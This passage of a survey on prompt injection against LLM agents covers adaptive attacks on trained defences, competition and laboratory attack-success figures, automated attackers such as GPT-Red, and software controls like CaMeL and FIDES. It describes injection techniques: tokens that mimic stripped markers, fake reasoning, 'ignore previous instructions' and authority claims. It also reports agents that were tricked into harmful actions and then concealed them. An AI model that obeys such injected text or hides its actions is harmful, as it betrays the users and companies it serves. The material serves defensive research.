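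Both defences use software to strip their reserved markers from untrusted text, so the adapted attack replaced those markers with the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to theirs. The filter did not remove these tokens, and the model apparently treated them much like the real markers. Adapting the handwritten attack in the same way had little effect.

The defended models had also become less useful. The developers had compared the defended and undefended models' answers with those of an older model, and found that both beat it about equally often. Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models directly with the undefended one. A judging model preferred StruQ's answers to the original Llama's in 21.6% of cases and SecAlign's in 36.4%, whereas equally good models would score about 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and to 0.34 with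 SecAlign. A recruiting department that adopted either model would be better protected, but its assessments of honest CVs would probably be worse.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model remained useful, but a handwritten attack that needed no adaptation scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets.

Pandya and colleagues gave the attacker even more information: the model's weights, the full prompt and details of any filters. Their attack first searches for tokens that shift the model's attention weights towards the injected instruction, then starts an ordinary gradient search from those tokens. Each search ran for 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 runs of the model per example.

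They tested 40 examples in which the attacker wanted the answer to begin with a particular word. Success against SecAlign depended on how many tokens the attacker could add around the instruction:

| Added tokens | SecAlign on Llama 3 8B | SecAlign on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 75% |
| 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The developers limited attacks to 20 tokens in their own tests, but an applicant's CV can easily run to a thousand words. On Llama, the attack's success rate at 20 tokens was less than a third of its rate at 35. Pandya and colleagues recommend testing at several token budgets and judging a defence by how slowly the attacker's success rate grows as the budget increases.

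StruQ was weaker. An ordinary gradient attack succeeded on 28 of the 40 examples with Mistral and 23 with Llama. The new attack succeeded on 10 and 8 of the remaining examples, which brought the combined success rate to 95% for Mistral and 77.5% for Llama.

### Larger and newer models

Jia, Pandya and their colleagues used gradient attacks only on small, open models. Hofer and colleagues ran gradient and model-guided attacks on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with GPT-5 among the targets. They tested models without added defences, so their results concern only the resistance built in by each model's maker.

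Model-guided search succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in less than 5% on GPT-5. Gradient attacks developed on the small models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. These rates are averages over all trials, in which each attack text ran six times. The best method broke 30% of the scenarios on GPT-5 at least once in four independent searches, a measure closer to the one Nasr and colleagues used. A company that read only the averages from this experiment could easily underestimate a persistent attacker.

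Model size explains only part of the difference. Gradient attacks developed on Qwen3-4B still worked in 24% to 30% of trials on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but in less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks seem to work mainly within one family of models, probably because those models are designed and trained in similar ways.

The attacks that worked also differed between models. Texts that claimed authority or announced a system override often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. They usually had no effect on GPT-5, which often responded with a request to the user for more details instead of acting, and this stopped the attack. GPT-5 was more vulnerable to texts that looked like a normal part of the document, such as payment details in a bill. In that example, its response flagged the account number as unusual and requested confirmation, but its plan still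 included the attacker's details. This makes it harder to catch injections by looking for suspicious phrases.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and attackers now have better models too. The researchers found that stronger models wrote much more effective attacks. For attacks meant to work across many tasks, replacing GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%, and against GPT-5 from 0.4% to 4.7%. Safety training sometimes hindered the attacks, because some attack models refused to help and some wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

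### Retraining on varied attacks

Developers can use the same search methods to improve a defence by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. He et al. tested the obvious approach, collecting as many attacks as possible, with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith succeeded on more of the 560 practice tasks for both models tested and collected more attacks, with 7,132 against RL-Hammer's 4,282 on Qwen3-4B.

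They then retrained the models on each collection and attacked them with three methods not used in the training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method broke. The PIPETTE column is for a third collection, which the researchers built with their own tool, designed to gather varied examples.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
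|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying recorded good behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying recorded good behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection gave weaker protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four tests, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks, and only the gap between 11 and 19 is large. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates are not typical of everyday use.

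He and colleagues think that the tools kept rewording a few techniques. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it in the wording, which an attack model can change without changing the trick. PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack, builds a catalogue of techniques and gives an extra reward of

S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it does not, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the catalogue already explains it. A reworded old trick earns almost nothing, and neither does a novel text that fails.

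Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection in all four tests. This supports the case for variety but does not prove it, because PIPETTE also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B). Variety matters in testing too. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that an evaluation that omits a technique can overstate robustness, even if it searches the others thoroughly. It reports that the system used to attack Gemini 4 in tests is rewarded for new techniques, not new wordings.

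The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. After about 250 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks on three models, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% before training. The agents also remained useful. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. By contrast, training Llama to copy recorded behaviour from the older collections had cut its rate from 40% to about 16%.

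This is the most encouraging result for trained defences, but the attacker was fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, with no instructions about how PIPETTE works. The same attacker broke at most 12.5% of tasks on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the 70-billion version with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 10% as the highest success rate an attacker could reach against PIPETTE.

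### Whether such attackers are realistic

Pandya and colleagues concede that their assumption of full access is "often unrealistic". A job applicant, for example, cannot inspect the model's weights, read the system prompt or watch the recruiter's assistant call its tools. At best, the applicant finds out whether they are invited to an interview. Sending 800 versions of a CV would also attract attention.

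Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much it costs to break them. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows a system's design, because designs leak and a secure system should survive that. Nasr and colleagues also do not accept a day's work on a cluster of rented processors as a serious barrier. Their reply is a good answer to a developer who claims near-zero attack success, but it is less useful to a company that also needs to know what an attack would cost.

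The experiments give some evidence of how much effort these attacks take. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt-level defence needed 14 queries or fewer, and the search did not use the model's weights. Hofer and colleagues spent about 36 minutes on one processor searching for an attack on a single task, and 2.4 hours searching for one meant to work on many tasks.

An attacker can also develop an attack on a copy of the target system. For example, an applicant who knows or guesses which commercial model the company uses can buy access to it, write a similar system prompt and test CVs on this copy until one works. How well the attack transfers depends on the target model. On Qwen3-4B, attacks developed on office, banking and chat tasks worked almost as well on travel tasks that were not used in the search. On GPT-5, their success on the travel tasks fell to zero.

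Limits on repeated attempts therefore help, but they are easy to overrate. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would need 231 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The recruiting department could notice 231 applications from the same person, but it would see only the final CV if the applicant had made the other 230 attempts on a copy of the screening system.

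## Measurements of frontier models: public competitions and laboratories' own tests

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences on models from 2025 or earlier. Developers of leading models have since put much more effort into training them to resist injection, and several publish test results with each release. The improvement is large against known attacks but smaller against new attacks written by a capable model, where it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

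### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week public contest in indirect prompt injection, sponsored by several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

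The 41 scenarios covered agents that call text-based tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Entrants could read the conversation so far, knew the exact action they had to make the agent take, and wrote text to fill one gap in an email, file or web page. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The entrant writes part of a marketing email, and succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

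In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. A similar attack on the recruiter's assistant would make it forward the other applicants' CVs and then report only the new scores. This requirement lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases met the other conditions, so its attack success rate is 8.5%.

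That was the highest rate among the 13 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Both rates are shares of all attempts, including drafts that entrants tested but never submitted for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. In the main rounds, entrants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A vendor could therefore truthfully report the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in this contest as 0.5% of attempts or 35% of scenarios.

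More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Later results from the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) are similar, with attacks compromising 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 but only 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2% can't be taken at face value because a spending limit cut its runs short.

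Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange, because a real attacker rarely sees the conversation or knows which tools the agent has. That is reasonable for attackers as skilled as the average entrant, but entrants' skill varied widely. One entrant wrote all 63 versions of the most widely successful template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contest with more entrants this skilled, or with a better automated attacker, could produce higher rates.

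### Old attacks on newer models

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reran the contest's human attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The one recorded success was a grading error.

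This is real progress against attackers who copy published injections.

The figures are less informative about new attacks. Most of the attacks in the collection had beaten weaker models, and such attacks rarely worked against strong ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Gray Swan also gave each participating laboratory the attacks on that laboratory's models to help improve them, although Wallace and colleagues describe the human attacks in their test as held out from training. As with AgentDojo's forged note, a secure model must score highly on the collection, but a high score is no longer much of a guide to how secure a model is.

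### Figures in the laboratories' safety reports

Laboratories publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. The most useful reports separate results by number of attempts and type of agent. VentureBeat summarised Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

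The difference between 0% and 78.6% is far larger than most differences between rival models. Figures for a coding agent are almost irrelevant to the recruiter's assistant if it works by clicking through a mail program.

Later Claude models improved further. In its review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, the company Digital Applied (2026) gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If those are shares of individual attempts, attackers could have broken anywhere from 0.41% of scenarios, if every attempt succeeded in the scenarios they broke, to 82% (200 × 0.41%), if each success came from a different scenario. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result then recorded on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

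Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that in Google's tests the model followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or email in 0.7% of cases, but does not give the number of attempts or describe the safeguards. The figure is probably the same kind of measurement as the under-1% results on old contest attacks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the model's resistance to injection world class, but finds Google's 217-page safety report frustrating because it is often impossible to tell what the scores mean.

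OpenAI reported few GPT-5.6 failures when attacks arrived directly in the chat and more when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Companies that use agents to process incoming mail and documents mostly face the second kind of attack.

Even when two laboratories hire the same tester, their figures may not be comparable. Gray Swan has trained an automated attacker called Shade, partly on techniques from its contests. Gray Swan tested a model called Beam by replaying 85 recorded agent sessions and adding an injection to each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the attacker had been trained against Claude models, and that a model may behave oddly when continuing a session that another model began. If few attacks succeed against a different model, that could be partly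 because the attacker was not trained against it.

Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with using no system prompt. It also largely resolved some child-safety problems with Mythos 5 by editing that prompt while it worked on a fix through training. These results concern harmful requests from users, not injection, but they support the case for using prompts to correct behaviour quickly. For injection, Google writes in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* that system prompts alone cannot solve the problem.

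### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model trained to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues built it with self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves.

In each round, software picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider's text could plausibly arrive, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red, the attacker, a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. Automatic checks reject the final version if it changes anything an outsider could not reach. The defender then runs with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and still completes the user's task.

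When the attacker trained against only one defender, it tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks, a weakness He and colleagues also found in earlier attack tools. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They describe this as the largest safety training run ever documented.

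Early in training, the attacks were crude variations on "ignore previous instructions". Later ones were subtler. In one, the planted text imitated the defender's private reasoning, including a made-up policy and the conclusion that the policy required a certain command. The defender then continued as if it had reached that conclusion itself. Human entrants in the Gray Swan contest had found the same technique, which succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among 27 techniques.

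On scenarios from that contest, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entrants when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and better when it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did even better, though Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that it would not generate.

They also tried GPT-Red on a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation of it. After practising on the simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false data that labelled the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

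OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from earlier versions to train its models from GPT-5.2 onwards. The gains were substantial:

- In direct injections that used fake reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, with practice attempts allowed and no safeguards outside the model, the average success rate was below 4%. It had been higher for each earlier model in the comparison.
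- On attacks, datasets and a whole field of work (coding agents) that OpenAI kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in every test and 89% in the best one. Errors in the grading keep any model from reaching 100%.

The held-out tests are the most persuasive because they show that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though incompletely. The result below 4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same model that then tested it. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks spread over several turns.

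None of these gains came from better system prompts. A company that moves its assistant from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 gets the protection without changing its instructions, and it could not get the same protection on the older model by rewriting them.

### A stronger attacker with harmless goals

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, suspected that high scores on existing tests partly reflected models' ability to recognise harmful instructions, rather than to separate the user's instructions from those of an untrusted source. In most tests, the attacker tries to cause obvious harm, such as theft. A model might refuse because it recognises theft, but still follow a harmless instruction from the same source.

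They therefore built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker, with almost every detail matching.

The attacker is a group of 16 copies of a language model, in eight teams of two. Each copy can test 20 texts on the target, so the group has up to 320 attempts per scenario. The copies post notes on a shared board and can see the best attacks so far. Each team starts with a strategy from a library that the researchers compiled by attacking an older Gemini model. A nearly successful attack earns a partial score, so the group can see whether it is getting closer.

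The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. Google's defences outside the model were switched off.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
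| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon also resisted every attack by the two older Flash models within 150 attempts, so a laboratory that had tested it only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score. But when Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Old contest attacks, by contrast, succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. With only 100 scenarios, the 34% success rate is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way, which is too little to change the contrast.

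The attacker broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in the remaining 170, so a larger budget would probably have broken others. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better than weaker attackers at making its chosen action look like something the user's task required, a technique similar to the one that defeated sandwiching. It also chose wording less likely to arouse suspicion.

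In the researchers' tests where each Gemini model attacked itself, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Resistance rose sharply only between the first two models. Since then, better attackers have cancelled out most of the improvement in the targets, and the difference between 82% and 87% could be due to chance.

The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios at the full budget, despite high scores on tests of general ability. A company might choose such a model to keep candidates' data on its own computers. This protects the data from the model's supplier but makes the assistant easier for an applicant to manipulate.

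Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. Google ran Argon without its usual safety filters in both roles, and the public version might refuse an outsider's request to write attacks. The strongest freely downloadable attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, did much worse, each breaking only about 3% of scenarios against Argon within 150 attempts. Concealing the target's reasoning also helps the defender. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning and none when it could not.

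Because the goals are harmless, the rates are a poor estimate of how often an attacker could steal something. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to harm. For example, an attacker could hold files to ransom by having an agent list them, encrypt them and delete the originals, each of which is a routine task. The reply is somewhat persuasive for office agents, because their most consequential actions tend to look ordinary. Safety training does not teach a model to refuse a request to invite a candidate to interview, for instance.

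The researchers ran one small comparison with Google's outside defences switched on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 attempts per scenario, they broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the Gemini targets. An attack from a public toolkit broke two. The low number can't be attributed to the defences alone, because the goals were openly harmful and the attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts. The experiment included no Claude or GPT models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6's training would withstand the same attacker.

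### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.7%, the figure for Argon, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

Real attempts do not follow the formula. In 2025 Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and a hundred attempts. The attack success rates were well below the prediction at a hundred:

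| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent | Two kinds of scenario (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula uses the same value of p for every scenario, but some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attacker can never succeed in 37% of scenarios and has a 7.46% chance per attempt in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, so the overall success rate levels off at 63%. The last column shows how closely this hypothetical mixture matches the measurements. Variation in difficulty always makes the average lower than the formula predicts, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or never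 can.

The contest results fit the same explanation. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the gap is because entrants chose which scenarios to spend time on.

A flattening curve does not prove that the remaining scenarios are safe. If each attempt against the resistant 37% had a 0.05% chance of success instead of zero, the overall success rate would be only about two percentage points higher after a hundred attempts, a difference that a test could easily miss. After a thousand attempts, it would be about 15 points higher.

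Attempts also depend on one another because attackers reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again, whereas a fresh attempt on the same models succeeded only around 1% of the time. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding text that works, and an attacker who has found it is much more likely to succeed than the published rate suggests.

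Letting an attacker learn from its failures has a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues gave one attack model a fixed number of attempts, either as separate tries or in a sequence where it could see the earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues found that techniques learned on one task also help with others. When Argon could add each successful technique to its library for use in later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance within 150 attempts fell from 34% to 5%.

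Dependence between companies' outcomes affects both the chance that any attack succeeds and the number of companies deceived together. Suppose 100 companies use the same screening assistant, an applicant sends all of them the same doctored CV, and such CVs work 1% of the time on average. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success, and more than three would be rare. If the assistants all responded identically, there would be a 99% chance that no company was deceived and a 1% chance that all 100 were. The expected number of successes is one in both cases.

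## Tests of controls outside the model

Training does not stop every attack, so companies can also assume that some will work and use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

Testers of a prompt or a trained model have to search for texts that deceive it, and failing to find one proves little. When the control is outside the model, they can instead assume that the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a system for limiting what agents may do, simulates a fully compromised model for this purpose. If the software still blocks the attacker's tool calls, the result does not depend on how the injection is worded.

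### Ideas from older computer security

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions required for its task. The recruiter's assistant needs to read new applications and send invitations, but it doesn't need to open payroll files or delete mail.

A reference monitor is software that checks every action against a set of rules before the action happens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The report required a monitor that no program could bypass, that nobody could tamper with, and that was small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. A second language model that judges whether a tool call looks safe does not meet the standard, because an attacker can deceive that model too.

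Information-flow labels record who could have written a piece of data and who may read it. Software attaches the labels and carries them over to anything derived from the data. If the assistant combines x and y, the result's labels are:

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the assistant writes a comparison of CVs from two applicants, Ada and Ben. Each applicant is allowed to read only their own CV, while the recruiters are allowed to read both. Only the recruiters are therefore allowed to read the comparison, although either applicant could have influenced it. The software can refuse to email it to Ada, regardless of what caused the model to try to send it.

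### CaMeL and the recruiter's assistant

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines these ideas. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the system builds on his 2023 "Dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

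Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to score the new applications and invite everyone who scores 8 or more. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. A planning model receives the recruiter's request and a list of tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches each application and passes the CV to a separate reading model, which has no tools.
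3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and its permitted readers. A score that comes from a CV carries the CV's untrusted label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the policy is a small function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The program might look like this:

```
for application in get_new_applications():
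    score = ask_reader("Score this CV from 0 to 10",
                       application.cv, output=integer)
    if score >= 8:
        send_email(to=application.sender, body=INVITATION)
```

If a CV contains a hidden instruction to send the other applicants' CVs to an outside address, the reading model may try to follow it, but that model has no mail tool, and the interpreter accepts only a whole number from it. The planning model never receives the instruction, and its program has no step that sends a CV. The attack therefore fails even if the reading model treats the instruction as genuine.

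Labels matter when a program takes a tool call's argument from untrusted text. The recruiter might ask the assistant to send the shortlist to the hiring manager, whose address is in the latest mail about the post. An attacker who sends a later mail about the post can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The plan is then correct but the recipient is wrong. The Dual LLM design had this weakness. In CaMeL, the address keeps the mail's untrusted label when it is passed to the call, and the interpreter can refuse to send the message or ask the recruiter to confirm it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, states the guarantee that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value the software accepts as trusted.

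A hidden line that asks for a high score can still make the reading model return 10 for a CV that deserves 3, and the program will then send an invitation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this "branch steering". Untrusted data can determine which of the planned steps the program takes, but it cannot add a new step.

Labels do not solve this problem, because the score has to depend on the CV. The software cannot tell a score of 10 that the applicant earned from one that an injection produced. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building injection tests, defines the difference by authority, under which candidates may describe their qualifications but may not decide who gets hired. This is a sensible definition of an attack, but somebody has to read the CV to apply it.

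CaMeL makes the possible harm much smaller. The program scores each CV separately, so a line hidden in one CV cannot lower another applicant's score or reach their data. At worst, the company interviews someone it would otherwise have rejected.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action:

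| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action picked, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results cannot add to or change the list of planned tool calls | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
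| Dual LLM | The model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes the whole program before it runs on untrusted data | Falsify the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query that the model wrote from the message |

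"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a CV-screening assistant among its ten case studies. The paper recommends using an isolated model to turn each CV into scores or fixed fields, such as years of experience, which ordinary software then ranks. If the recruiter also wants a written comparison, a model that has seen no CVs writes a template with blanks, and isolated models fill them in. A hostile applicant can still claim 20 years of experience, but cannot use a CV to make the system reject everyone who worked for a rival company.

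These patterns work by making an agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, so they recommend building agents for particular applications.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

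- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The recruiter's assistant has all three. The company could fix this by letting it draft invitations but not send them, or by letting it send mail only to approved recipients.

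The rule is based on how data theft works. Hostile text has to reach the agent, the agent has to reach the data, and the data has to get out. Other kinds of harm need fewer steps. For example, an assistant with no private data could still send spam from the company's account if an applicant deceived it. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it does not cover spam or misinformation in the agent's answers. The article gives examples but no test results.

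### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses labels but lets the model choose its next step as it works. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

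FIDES has two basic policies. One forbids consequential tool calls that untrusted data could have influenced. The other forbids sending data to anyone not permitted to read it.

The first policy, applied strictly, would stop the assistant from inviting anyone based on a CV. FIDES allows exceptions for answers that carry very little information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a score from 0 to 10 at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. That is too little to hold an instruction or another candidate's address, so the company might let a score trigger an invitation, even though an applicant could still falsify the score.

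*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor placed between an existing agent and its tools. The monitor allows only the tool calls and arguments listed in its rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could deceive that model too, so a logic solver compares the old rules with the new ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while changes that add permissions need approval.

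Such rules need careful design. The recruiter's assistant has to write to applicants, and the attacker is one of them, so a rule that allows mail to any applicant would let a model following injected instructions send the attacker everyone else's CV. The company could prevent this by also restricting the message to the standard invitation. CaMeL and FIDES would block it through their lists of permitted readers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks a call's arguments but not where the data in them came from.

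### Protection and cost in tests

According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL blocked every injection of the kind it is meant to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so a company that pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much.

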